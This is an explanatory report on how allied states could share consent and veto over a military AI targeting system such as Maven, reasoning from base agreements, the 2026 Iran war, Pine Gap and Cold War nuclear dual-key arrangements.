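# Multi-state consent and veto over the crisis use of shared military AI systems

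## What is a shared military AI system, and what counts as a veto over it?

A shared military AI system is one whose data, computers, software or outputs belong to or serve more than one allied state. Allies have shared bases, radars and surveillance aircraft for decades, under rules about who may use them and who may refuse. They now share software as well. The US military's main AI platform, the Maven Smart System, has users in allied forces, and NATO's military headquarters runs its own version. When allies disagree about whether to fight, it matters whether one of them can use the shared system over another's objection.

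No published agreement appears to set a rule on which governments must agree before one of them uses a shared military AI system in a crisis. NATO's revised AI strategy, for instance, sets out six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness and traceability, and calls for growing interoperability between members' AI systems, but it contains no such rule. Anyone asking how one might work has to reason from older arrangements, such as those for foreign bases and nuclear weapons, and from how the AI systems work.

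### What the system does in a crisis

Maven, which the data-integration company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-documented example. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how it works. The software combines feeds from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals on one map. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources. Image-recognition models search the video and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. On the same screen, an officer picks a box, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, lets staff ask questions in plain English and looks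 for patterns across thousands of detections. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Maven was then running with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. During the preparations, the two systems produced hundreds of possible targets with exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post sources cited in *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026). The Decoder, citing a Guardian report, adds that the system recommends weapons based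 on stock levels and past performance, and evaluates the legal grounds for a strike.

Much of this comes from unnamed officials and the manufacturer's demonstrations. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI tools and said that humans would always make the final decisions, but named no system. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed. The number of strikes has official backing, but no outsider can say how many depended on Maven.

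Claude's own contribution is even harder to determine. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that helps the other modules work together, and notes that the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess bomb damage are older than any language model. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, sources called Claude a critical tool for sorting information and said that staff also used it to identify potential targets. Both accounts could be right, because staff can come to rely heavily on a component that the system could work without.

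A strike on the first day of the Iran war shows how much targeting depends on accurate data. A missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed between 156 and 175 people, depending on the count. A preliminary American inquiry found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and that the intelligence files had never been updated. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a likelier cause than new technology. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November. Whatever part AI played, nobody corrected an out-of-date entry in one agency's records during the targeting process, and in a shared system that agency could belong to an ally.

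### The parts, and who can hold them

Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* divides military AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and shows how an enemy could attack each. For the question of consent a finer division is more useful, because a state can hold any one of these six things without the others:

- Data: the images, radar tracks, intercepts and reports that go in, both live and stored.
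- Compute: the processors and data centres on which a model is trained and run. Whoever controls the building can cut the power or the network.
- Model weights: the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They are a file, and whoever holds a usable copy and suitable processors can run it without asking its maker.
- Software: the map, the user accounts, the permissions and the links to other systems. The person who administers it determines which user sees what.
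- Outputs: target lists, coordinates, proposed courses of action. They are small and easy to copy. A set of coordinates fits in a text message.
- Weapons that act on the outputs. An ally can share the first five and still keep its missiles entirely to itself.

Maven is already split in roughly this way, although the main parties are all American. Palantir supplies the software, government agencies supply intelligence and image-recognition models, and outside companies supply the language model. The BBC reports that some allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington. If states took the place of the agencies and companies, the system would be fully shared.

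The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly shows how much control the maker of a model keeps after delivery. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and, according to Tangermann in *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*, accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic responded in court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see what the Pentagon did with a deployed model, according to Axios (2026), in *Anthropic*.

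The company had an obvious interest in that answer. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, records that the government itself abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. A federal appeals court still upheld the designation in September, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. This suggests that a maker can influence a copy running on someone else's machines before delivery and at each update, but very little in between.

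Replacing the model took the Pentagon months. Hegseth ordered the change on 27 February and set a six-month deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on 10 September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said that staff were still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and the Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped. These accounts conflict, and no public record shows which is right for Maven in particular. In either case, the war continued while the Pentagon changed suppliers.

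### Consultation, authorisation and veto

People use the word "veto" loosely in this area, so the terms need defining. *Consultation* is a duty to ask or inform an ally before acting, but the acting state still makes the decision. A defence minister who phones her counterpart, hears him object and sends the aircraft anyway has consulted him. *Joint authorisation* means that an action may go ahead only if each of the named states approves it. For example, two governments might agree that their common drones will cross a certain border only on an order that both ministers have signed.

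A *formal veto* is a right, written in an agreement or procedure, to forbid an action by refusing approval. If a base treaty requires the host's permission for combat flights and the host refuses, any such flight breaks the treaty, though the aircraft can still take off. A *practical veto* is the ability to prevent an action by withholding something it needs, whether or not any agreement grants that right. If bombers cannot reach their target without a country's fuel, that country has a practical veto because it can decline to refuel them.

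Joint authorisation gives each named state a formal veto, but not a practical one unless somebody builds the approval into the equipment. Hegseth's accusation blurred this difference. Anthropic's contract terms were a formal limit of a sort because they forbade certain uses, but the company said it could not enforce them once the Pentagon had the model. One person familiar with the programme told the Washington Post that, if Anthropic tried to cut off access, the administration could use government powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready.

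Two more terms come from nuclear command. *Positive control* is the ability to make a system act when ordered, such as having a drone take off when its commander sends the order. *Negative control* is the ability to prevent a system from acting, even after another state has ordered it to. An allied officer has negative control if the drone will not start without a code that the officer holds.

Every added veto creates another way for the system to stand idle when most of its owners want it to act. Suppose three states must all approve, and each has a 90 per cent chance of saying yes in time. If their answers are independent, all three approve in about 73 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real allies influence one another, so this figure is only an illustration.

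### Where consent could attach

A government could give or refuse its consent at six points, and agreement at one of them need not imply agreement at the next.

1. Hosting. A state allows the data centre on its territory, perhaps with conditions on what may run there.
2. Admitting data. A state connects its radars or passes on its intelligence, and may limit the purposes for which others use it. Intelligence services call their version of this originator control: the supplier of a piece of intelligence decides who may receive it and for what.
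3. Switching the system on for an operation. The allies may have agreed to watch a border together without having agreed to plan an air campaign.
4. Changing the model. A new model may rank targets differently or refuse different requests. After the Pentagon's switch, Michael said, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from xAI, far faster than both. An ally that had tested and accepted the old model would have had reason to look again.
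5. Releasing outputs. Someone decides which allies may see a target list. Maven has a tool for this, which tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and sends releasable products to partner networks automatically.
6. Using force on the strength of the outputs.

A veto at the last point suits a missile launch better than it suits a system like Maven. A launch is a single event, so a government can attach its consent to that one order, and nothing before it needs to be undone. Maven has no such moment. Most parts of the US military were using it every day before the war began, according to the Washington Post report in The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

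Even a single strike involves several steps. As Defense One describes them, a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets along with a no-strike list, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff issue orders to the units. Maven can speed up several of these steps. By the time anyone asks for permission to fire, the system has already influenced which targets are on the list. War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for this narrowing of choices before the commander sees them.

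The faster strikes come, the harder it is to seek permission for each one. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure overstates the time pressure, since planners had prepared many of the targets before the war and staff can work on several at once. But Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate that the Americans were still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which by the same calculation leaves three to five minutes for each. Several cabinets could not approve individual strikes at that rate, but they could approve an operation, a region or a class of target and let a commander act within those limits (*pre-delegation*). Their consent would then cover targets that nobody had yet identified.

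### Three states and one strike

Suppose state A hosts the data centre. State B supplies the model and software, and also has the missiles. State C supplies sensor data from radars and drones along a disputed coast. All three have used the system for a year to watch shipping. Now B wants to use it to strike missile batteries on that coast, and C opposes the strikes.

| State | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
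|---|---|---|
| A, the host | The whole installation, for all users, by cutting power or network | A second copy running elsewhere |
| B, the supplier | Updates, technical support and its own strikes | A's use of a working copy that is already in A's data centre |
| C, the data source | New data from its sensors | Use of data already copied and of targets already found |

C objects to the strikes but has the least control over the system. It can cut its feed, but the effect depends on the target. Cutting it does almost nothing to protect a fixed bunker, because B has had the coordinates for months. It may be decisive if the targets are launchers that move every night and B has no other sensor on that stretch of coast. With 179 sources or so, B probably does have another. Cutting the feed would then make the strikes less accurate without preventing them, and could put more civilians at risk,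 though C objected partly to protect them.

A has the strongest switch, but can't use it selectively. Shutting down the data centre would stop the strike planning and also the common picture that A and C may need to see an attack coming. To block only the strikes, A would need control over the software's permissions, which B administers. If B keeps a copy of the weights, the software and the stored data at home, A's shutdown delays B by some hours or days. C's best option may therefore be to persuade A before B has made the copy.

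B can call off the strikes because the missiles are its own. Its power over A and C depends on where the model's weights are stored. If A has a copy it can run without help, B can do little more than withhold improvements. If B keeps the weights at home and gives A and C only network access to the model, it can cut both off in minutes.

Suppose C now has a formal veto, in the form of a signed agreement that nobody will use the system for strikes without the approval of all three. B would have to break its word to go ahead, and it might well decide that the alliance is worth more than the missile batteries. Nothing in the data centre would stop it, though. B could also take the coordinates it already has, plan the raid on its own computers and claim that it never used the shared system for the strikes. C could contest that claim only if the agreement covered the system's outputs as well as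 the system itself, and someone other than B kept the record of who had taken which outputs.

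## What say does a host state have over foreign forces and facilities on its soil?

A host such as state A, which has the data centre on its territory, has a strong but blunt power to cut off the system's use. Real host states have held a similar power over American bombers, tanker aircraft and listening stations since the early Cold War, and several have put their rights in writing. Foreign forces need a government's permission to be in its country, so nobody disputes that it can keep them out. The agreements differ on whether the foreign state must ask permission only once, when the base opens, or before each new war or each flight.

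### Three written rules

The British rule is the oldest of the three. American bombers came to East Anglia during the Berlin crisis of 1948, supposedly for a short stay, and after the Korean War began, Clement Attlee's government wanted terms for their use. Attlee's successor, Winston Churchill, gave Parliament the resulting terms in December 1951. The use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of the ..." (Hansard, 1951). Churchill and President Truman reaffirmed this in the same words in a communiqué on 9 January 1952 (Truman Library, 1952).

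This is joint authorisation, because the Americans need British consent. But the sentence does not specify who gives the answer, how quickly, or what happens if the two governments disagree. Churchill was replying to an MP, Sydney Silverman, who wanted to know whether the American atomic bombers would have to leave if the United States entered a war that Britain wished to stay out of. He repeated the formula without adding to it.

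In 1957 an MP asked Harold Macmillan which part of the understanding governed the American decision to put the bombers in Britain on fifteen-minute alert. Macmillan answered that none of it did, because the understanding concerned the use of the bases and not the readiness of the forces there (Hansard, 1957). Three years later he confirmed that joint decision was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960). Britain therefore has a say over any kind of war that the Americans fight from its bases, but not over their preparations for one. Keeping bombers on fifteen-minute alert also leaves the two governments very little time for a joint decision.

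The Ministerio de Defensa's *Convenio de cooperación para la defensa* (2014) reprints Spain's 1988 defence agreement with the United States, with its later amendments. Article 2 lets American forces use Spanish bases and airspace for purposes within the agreement's "bilateral or multilateral" scope. Any use beyond that scope needs "the prior authorisation of the Spanish Government". In Article 24 both countries recognise Spain's full sovereignty and control over its territory and airspace, and Article 25 sorts American flights by how much permission each needs.

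| Flight | What Spain requires |
|---|---|
| Aircraft stationed in Spain, within the agreed numbers, using the named bases | Compliance with Spanish air traffic rules |
| Supply flights with no dignitaries, dangerous goods, or passengers or cargo that Spain might find controversial | A general authorisation, renewed every three months |
| Other American military flights | A request 48 hours ahead |
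| Any flight for a purpose beyond the agreement's scope | Prior authorisation from the government |
| An aircraft with an emergency in the air | Nothing; it may land at any Spanish airfield |

Spain can also notice a breach, because a Spanish officer commands each military control tower and every American flight through Spanish airspace needs an approved flight plan. If the two sides disagree about how the rules apply to a particular mission, they refer the question to a joint Spanish–American committee. But only Spain can authorise anything beyond the agreement, which gives it a formal veto. The main remaining dispute is over which wars fall outside the agreement.

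Japan formally has only a right to be consulted. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi and US Secretary of State Christian Herter exchanged letters on this on 19 January 1960, the day their governments signed a new security treaty. The World and Japan Database's *Exchanged Notes, Regarding the Implementation of Article VI* (1960) lists three matters that "shall be the subjects of prior consultation": major changes in the deployment of American forces into Japan, major changes in their equipment, and the use of bases there for "military combat operations to be undertaken from Japan". Operations under Article V of the treaty, which covers an armed attack on territory Japan administers, are exempt.

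The word "combat" narrows the rule. An earlier Japanese draft, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Japan to the Department of State*, would have covered all "military operations" outside Article V. That draft would probably have required consultation for a supply flight from Japan to a war elsewhere, while the final text arguably does not.

President Eisenhower made up for some of this weakness in a joint communiqué with Kishi, quoted in an American summary at the National Security Archive. He assured Kishi that the United States had no intention of acting "contrary to the wishes of the Japanese Government" on such matters. If a president keeps to that, Japan's consultation works almost like a veto. But it states one president's intention, and a later president who went ahead over a Japanese objection could still claim to have consulted.

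### Spain and Britain in the Iran war

The Iran war tested the Spanish and British rules within the same few days, and the two governments answered similar requests differently.

In the weeks before the attack, the Pentagon stationed at least 15 tanker aircraft at Rota, a naval base near Cádiz, and Morón, an air base near Seville. American officials also sounded out Madrid about basing B-52 and B-1B bombers in Spain as a reaction force that would destroy Iranian silos and launchers if Iran attacked NATO bases or allied countries. Spanish officials replied that they could not cooperate in an operation without a mandate from a body such as the United Nations, NATO or the European Union. The Americans dropped the idea and never made a formal request. Kurdistan24's *Spain Denies U.S. Access to Airspace and Military Bases for Iran Operations* attributes this account to government and military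 sources who spoke to El País.

The attack began on Saturday 28 February, and the tankers left for France and Germany that weekend. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez later told the Spanish Congress that his government had rejected every flight plan connected with the operation, including those for refuelling. Spain then closed its airspace to aircraft involved in the war, wherever they came from. It made an exception for emergencies, though Article 25 already gives American aircraft that right.

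As far as is publicly known, the Americans respected the refusal, though they needed extra time and fuel as a result. Bombers from England had to cross France and refuel over the Mediterranean. When France would not let them through, they flew around the Iberian peninsula and in through the Strait of Gibraltar, with tankers from the Portuguese Azores. Jordi Calvo, a researcher at the Centre Delàs, told the Catalan newspaper Ara that he thought President Trump had not forced the issue because the Americans had plenty of other bases. Ara's *What can the United States do at the Rota base?* (2026) also quotes Pol Molas, president of the Society for Military Studies, who considered the refusal a clear symbol with a limited effect, mainly on tankers.

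Spain refused to let its territory be used for the attack on Iran but continued the rest of its military cooperation. Kurdistan24 reports that the bases kept supporting American troops in Europe, and that Spanish air traffic controllers in Seville still guided American B-2 bombers through the international airspace over the strait on their way to Iran. Three American destroyers from Rota sailed to the eastern Mediterranean and helped shoot down ballistic missiles that had entered Turkish airspace. A host whose only option was to close the whole base would have found it much harder to refuse a single use.

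Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, also refused to let the Americans use British bases for the opening strikes. Iran then fired missiles and drones at countries across the Gulf, and narrowly missed British personnel at a base in Bahrain. On 1 March Starmer accepted a new American request. *PM statement on Iran* (Starmer, 2026) describes its purpose as "specific and limited" and defensive, which meant destroying Iranian missiles in their depots or the launchers used to fire them. The bases were RAF Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean. The next day, the government's leader in the House of Lords insisted that these were two separate decisions on two separate requests, according to Westminster Brief's *Middle East* (2026).

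Starmer approved a mission similar to one Spain had refused in advance, in which bombers would hit launchers after Iran had attacked friendly states. Spain asked whether an international body had authorised the operation, while Britain asked whether the particular strikes counted as self-defence. The base agreements gave each government the right to decide but contained neither test.

Eighteen American bombers reached Fairford between 6 and 13 March and began flying missions on the 10th. On 20 March, after a meeting described in the UK Government's *Statement on the conflict in the Middle East* (2026), British ministers widened the stated purpose. They confirmed that the agreement "includes" American operations against missile sites and other capabilities "being used to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The word "includes" made it sound as though the permission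 had always covered attacks on ships, but neither Starmer nor the legal summary had mentioned shipping on 1 March. The "specific and limited" permission grew in less than three weeks without needing a new agreement or vote, because the British government had stated the purpose itself and could restate it.

Refusals and permissions both drew political criticism. Al-Monitor notes that Trump repeatedly attacked Starmer over his response to the war. The Oman Observer's *UK allows US to use bases* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, accused Starmer of "putting British lives in danger" and said that Iran would exercise its right to self-defence. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, was still answering the United States in June. ABC Color's *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval* (2026) reports her reply that Spain would never support military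 action without the backing of international law, and that it remained a "responsible and committed" ally.

About two and a half months after the fighting had paused, Italy and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, still disagreed about whether Italian bases had been used in the war. Rutte said in an interview that 500 American aircraft had used them for the offensive. Italy denied on 24 June that its bases had served the war at all, according to Público's *Italia niega que EEUU haya usado sus bases para la guerra* (2026). The two may have been counting different things, since a transport aircraft that stops in Sicily with spare parts could be classed as part of the war effort or as routine traffic.

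The pause was the conditional ceasefire of 8 April, after which the United States began a blockade of Iranian ports (House of Commons Library, *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). Spain still stood by its refusal in June. Britain's permission had no public end date, and Starmer's government has since left office. Its successors can narrow, widen or end the permission, because the 1951 formula ties the decision to current circumstances rather than to an earlier cabinet's view of them.

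### What a host can check once the aircraft have gone

Starmer's permission depended on what the bombers hit, and their targets were thousands of kilometres from Gloucestershire. In the Lords debate, Lord True, for the Conservative opposition, asked how anyone would know whether each American mission fitted the defensive purpose, and who would decide. In the Commons the same day, MPs asked the foreign secretary whether the government would approve targets, monitor the results, and suspend access if a strike hit something other than a missile battery or store. She answered that "longstanding operational arrangements for partners and allies" would apply, according to a letter of 23 March from Human Rights Watch (2026) to the attorney general.

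Written questions produced little more. In Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026), an MP asked whether the government would assess each use of the bases. Al Carns, a defence minister, replied on 10 March that permissions were "considered on a case-by-case basis", with attention to the legal basis. In UK Parliament's *Iran* (2026), the ministry gave nearly the same reply on 3 June to a question about safeguards for civilians. Neither answer makes clear whether a "case" is one flight or a whole campaign. If it is a campaign, the government examined the case only once, at the start.

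The most detailed account of the problem is *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) by Drone Wars UK, which opposes the bombing. According to the report, an American operations centre, probably in Florida, uses American intelligence to assign targets to the Fairford bombers, and the base itself does little of the planning. A crew may take off without a target. In the 2003 Iraq war, bombers from Fairford joined a pool of aircraft over Iraq, and controllers called them in as targets appeared. Under that arrangement, a British officer could inspect every flight plan at Fairford without learning which targets the bombers would attack.

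Coalitions can stop a strike at that later stage through a "red card" holder, an officer in the operations centre who can forbid the use of his or her own country's aircraft in an attack that breaks that country's rules. Drone Wars UK thinks it unlikely that a British officer could use a red card to stop an American aircraft under American command. The Ministry of Defence declined to tell journalists whether Britain approved the targets beforehand or checked them afterwards. Drone Wars UK belongs to a coalition that campaigns against the flights, and much of its account is inference, but the ministry could easily have corrected it and has not publicly done so.

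Ordinary observers could check even less. Almost all the bombers flew without appearing on public flight trackers, and the Americans put up screens at Fairford that hid the loading of bombs. Spain has officers in the control towers and has the flight plans, but Calvo doubted that it could monitor every movement at Rota. He told Ara that the Americans could choose not to inform the Spanish, and the Spanish could choose not to ask. Molas pointed out that a pilot could declare a destination outside the Middle East, and that Spanish military police would not go onto the runway. When a C-17 transport flew from Rota to Sicily on 4 March, Spain's defence ministry did not explain where it was going.

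Even with perfect information about the targets, Britain could not have classed every strike as offensive or defensive. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* points out that American forces do not run separate offensive and defensive campaigns. The same bases, staffs and intelligence systems serve both. A strike on a launcher about to fire at Kuwait is clearly defensive, but a strike on a missile factory or a command post could be either. Strikes would also stop being defensive if Iran stopped attacking the Gulf states, so Britain would have to keep reviewing a permission it had already given.

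Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) points out that, under the British terms, a crew from Fairford could bomb a launcher that threatened Qatar but not one that threatened only American troops or Israel. Pilots might find that hard to accept in the middle of a war, and it may not be possible to tell whom a given launcher threatens.

Suppose a crew from Fairford destroys a launcher that had fired only at Israel. That strike is outside Britain's permission. To detect it, Britain would need American flight records to identify the aircraft that dropped the bomb, the American damage assessment to identify the launcher it hit, and the American target database to find out whom that launcher had fired at, if anyone recorded it. Central Command's software already ranks targets by importance, and it could presumably also label those that had "fired at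 a regional ally". A British officer with access to the database could then check the condition before a strike. Without both the label and the access, Britain would have to trust the United States to respect the condition.

### When the host shares responsibility

British ministers had a legal reason to draw the line where they did, even if they could not enforce it. A host state can be responsible for helping another state break international law. The general rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. It applies if the host knows the circumstances of the unlawful act and the act would also be unlawful if the host committed it. Lending an airfield can count as assistance.

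Under a second rule, in the UN General Assembly's Definition of Aggression, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression against a third. Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Just Security reads the rule literally and concludes that if the American and Israeli attack was aggression, a host that let the bombers fly would probably have committed aggression too. Chatham House argues that permission may not be enough without deeper involvement, though Britain would still have risked a share of the responsibility by agreeing to the first request. On either view, the first refusal was prudent, because the government never said it thought the opening attack was lawful.

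The permission of 1 March therefore needed a legal basis of its own. The UK Government (2026) published one the same day, in a summary of its legal position. Its argument has four steps:

1. Iran was attacking countries that had taken no part in the war.
2. Some of them had asked Britain for help, and international law allows a state to use or support force in the defence of others who ask for it (collective self-defence).
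3. Force was the only feasible way to deal with an attack still under way, provided that it was necessary and proportionate.
4. Britain could therefore facilitate "specific and limited defensive action" against missile facilities in Iran that had taken part in strikes on those countries.

The government did not say in the summary whether the original American and Israeli attack was lawful. Its argument holds either way, because Britain treats Iran's attacks on the Gulf states as a separate wrong, with a separate right of response.

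Lord Wolfson, the Conservatives' legal spokesman in the Lords, called the government's position "still weak and still wrong", according to Rozenberg's *UK will defend its allies*. Lord True asked why the bases could be used to protect other nations but not the Americans and Israelis when they were under attack. The objection has some force, because a launcher that fires at an American barracks is as dangerous as one that fires at a hotel in Dubai. Ministers avoided saying so, but the government's reasoning implies that the United States can't claim self-defence against the response if it started the war unlawfully.

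Legal scholars thought better of the reasoning than of its chances in practice. The University of Birmingham's *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis* judges the summary a significant improvement on earlier British cases for the use of force, including the one for invading Iraq in 2003. Just Security calls the basic logic compelling, but doubts that Britain has enough knowledge of American operations, or enough control over them, to keep to it. Chatham House also finds the summary unclear on whether the Americans were carrying out Britain's defence of the Gulf states or acting on their own account. Drone Wars UK noted later in March that the government had published no legal case for the wider target list of 20 March.

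Human Rights Watch questioned how the Americans fought, rather than whether they had a right to. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. Human Rights Watch, like the International Committee of the Red Cross, reads this as a duty to use whatever influence a state has over other states at war. The British government denies that the duty covers other states' conduct, and did so again in a High Court case in 2025. If Human Rights Watch is right, Britain increased its duty by setting conditions on what the Americans could target, because this showed that it had influence over them.

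This gives a host a reason not to ask what the forces on its soil are doing. A host that asks for target lists and reads them gains some control, but it also acquires the knowledge that Article 16 requires. If it never asks, it can plead ignorance about the launcher that had fired only at Israel. A critic would reply that Britain knew from the start that it could not tell one launcher from another, and that choosing not to find out is no excuse. The articles alone don't settle how far deliberate ignorance protects a state. The arrangement Calvo describes, in which the Americans do not inform and the Spaniards do not ask, would be legally convenient for both governments.

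A host state may be attacked over a war even if it has not allowed attacks from its territory. According to Chatham House, Gulf states with American bases insisted that they had permitted no attacks on Iran from their soil, but Iran struck them anyway. Their denials concerned launches, but a base can also help direct attacks launched elsewhere. Al Udeid, in Qatar, houses Central Command's forward headquarters and the operations centre that, according to Just Security, coordinates American air operations across the Middle East. Drone Wars UK says the centre was possibly involved in the strikes on Iran. If it was, officers in Qatar helped direct the strikes, even if Qatar was right that none were launched from its territory.

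### Pine Gap

Australia and the United States have jointly run Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, as a ground station for American satellites since 1970. It collects intelligence, including foreign signals, and passes on early warning of missile launches. Because no aircraft fly from Pine Gap, a government could not control its use in a war by closing a runway or rejecting flight plans.

Australian governments describe their consent to foreign military activity on their soil as "full knowledge and concurrence". Stephen Smith, then defence minister, defined both terms in a statement to Parliament in June 2013. Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail every capability or activity that is on its territory or uses Australian assets. Concurrence means that Australia approves the presence of a capability or function in support of goals it shares with the other country. Smith added that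 concurrence does not mean approving every activity or tasking. Later governments have kept the policy.

Australia's policy differs greatly from the British formula, under which an emergency brings the question back to both governments. The Australian government decides when a capability arrives or changes, and its approval then covers any task within the approved function. Suppose a satellite controlled from Pine Gap picks up the radio of a mobile missile launcher, and an American bomber destroys the launcher an hour later. Australia approved the collection of such signals long before, and the policy gives its ministers no separate decision on that launcher, or even on that war.

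This is practical because a station that collects signals all day can't wait for a minister to approve each one, and early warning of a missile is useless if it has to wait for a cabinet meeting. Australians also work throughout the facility, so their government can know much more about Pine Gap than Britain appears to know about the bombers from Fairford. But knowing about a task does not let Australia stop it. If ministers object to one war, under the policy they can either try to persuade Washington or withdraw their concurrence from a whole function, which could put early warning and the alliance at risk.

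Full knowledge also weakens a host state's legal defence. A British minister can say that nobody told him which launcher the bomber was going to hit. An Australian minister would find it harder to argue under Article 16 that Australia did not know what it was helping to do, because the Australian government has claimed for decades to understand everything that happens at Pine Gap.

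## How have allies shared authority over nuclear weapons?

Australia knows what Pine Gap does but has no separate say over individual tasks there. Several allies wanted that kind of say over American nuclear weapons, and some obtained it. Nuclear weapons are the most developed precedent for shared authority over one system, and allies have tried keys, coded locks, secret letters and committees. From 1959 to 1963, for example, launching an armed Thor missile from England required both a British crew and an American officer to act. Governments have never used these arrangements in war, so the evidence is about how they designed, argued over and rehearsed them.

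### Two keys for one missile

The Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, enough to reach the Soviet Union from eastern England but not from the United States. Britain received 60 Thors, which were operated by 20 Royal Air Force (RAF) squadrons. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the Americans had proposed to man the sites themselves, which was politically awkward for the British government. Britain therefore owned and operated the rockets, while the United States kept control of the warheads, as American law required.

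A launch would have gone as follows:

1. The president and the prime minister agree to fire.
2. The prime minister's coded order goes to RAF Bomber Command at High Wycombe, west of London, and from there to the RAF crew at the missile site.
3. The president's separate coded order goes to the US Air Force's 7th Air Division, also at High Wycombe, and from there to an American "authentication officer" at the same site.
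4. The RAF crew starts the countdown.
5. The American officer turns his key, which arms the warhead.
6. The countdown continues to launch.

If the American officer did nothing, the countdown would stop and the warhead would stay unarmed, but the officer's key could not launch the rocket unless the RAF crew also acted. Each government therefore had negative control, and neither had positive control without the other. In April 1957, Macmillan told Parliament that the Americans would have "negative control" but that only British personnel could fire the rockets.

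The arrangement worked because each government held something the other had no copy of. People can copy data and software, so a digital equivalent of the two keys would have to account for that. Thor also had weaknesses. Both orders passed through High Wycombe, so one attack there could have cut off both governments unless the commands had a reserve channel. The United States supplied all the spare parts, so it could have gradually disabled the missiles without using its key.

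### A lock with one owner

The American half of this control depended on an officer stationed among British airmen. American custody was sometimes weak elsewhere in Europe too. A study of the problem, summarised in a memo at the National Security Archive, proposed at least two American guards for every weapon in transit, who could have reported a theft by an allied army but would have had little chance of preventing it.

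The Americans' solution was the permissive action link, a coded lock built into the weapon that prevents anyone who has it from arming it without the right code. Two fears prompted the idea, according to the National Security Archive's headlines on the declassified papers, as reposted by the forum user bob10 (2020): "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy, according to the same headlines, wondered whether American control over the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law".

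With such a lock, a government can keep the code far from the weapon and send it only after deciding to use the weapon. Only the United States holds the codes, so the lock protects Washington against its allies and its own rogue officers but gives the allies no protection against Washington. Engineers could have added a second code for the host government, an electronic version of Thor's two keys, but no ally is publicly known to have received such a code.

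Britain considered a second key again in 1983, for the American cruise missiles about to arrive at British bases. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022), a history of NATO's nuclear decision-making during the Cold War, explains why the government decided against it. A second key would have changed "joint decision" into "joint control" and implied that Britain "had lost confidence" in the Americans. Italy, which was also due to receive the missiles, would have wanted a second key too.

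Britain kept a weaker way to obstruct a launch. The crews planned to drive the missiles to firing areas outside the base, and they needed help from the British authorities to do it. A US Senate report called this "an effective potential veto". But the crews could also have fired from inside the base, where closing the roads would not have stopped them.

### Four agreements on paper

Most allies that wanted a say in the use of nuclear weapons got a written promise instead of a key to the weapons. Four of these promises are at least partly public, and they vary a great deal.

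| Ally | Rule | Main limit | Physical check on American use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1958 | President and prime minister decide jointly | Covers only forces in Britain, and depends on "the circumstances at the time" | RAF crews for Thor, until 1963 |
| Italy, 1962 | Use only with both governments' agreement | The governments must take account of their NATO defence obligations | A second key for the Jupiter missiles, until 1963 |
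| Canada, 1963 and 1965 | Both governments authorise use | A military commander may act without Canada in an emergency | Canadian crews for the weapons assigned to them |
| West Germany, 1968 | The United States consults Bonn first | Covers only selective use, not all-out war | German crews for the weapons assigned to them |

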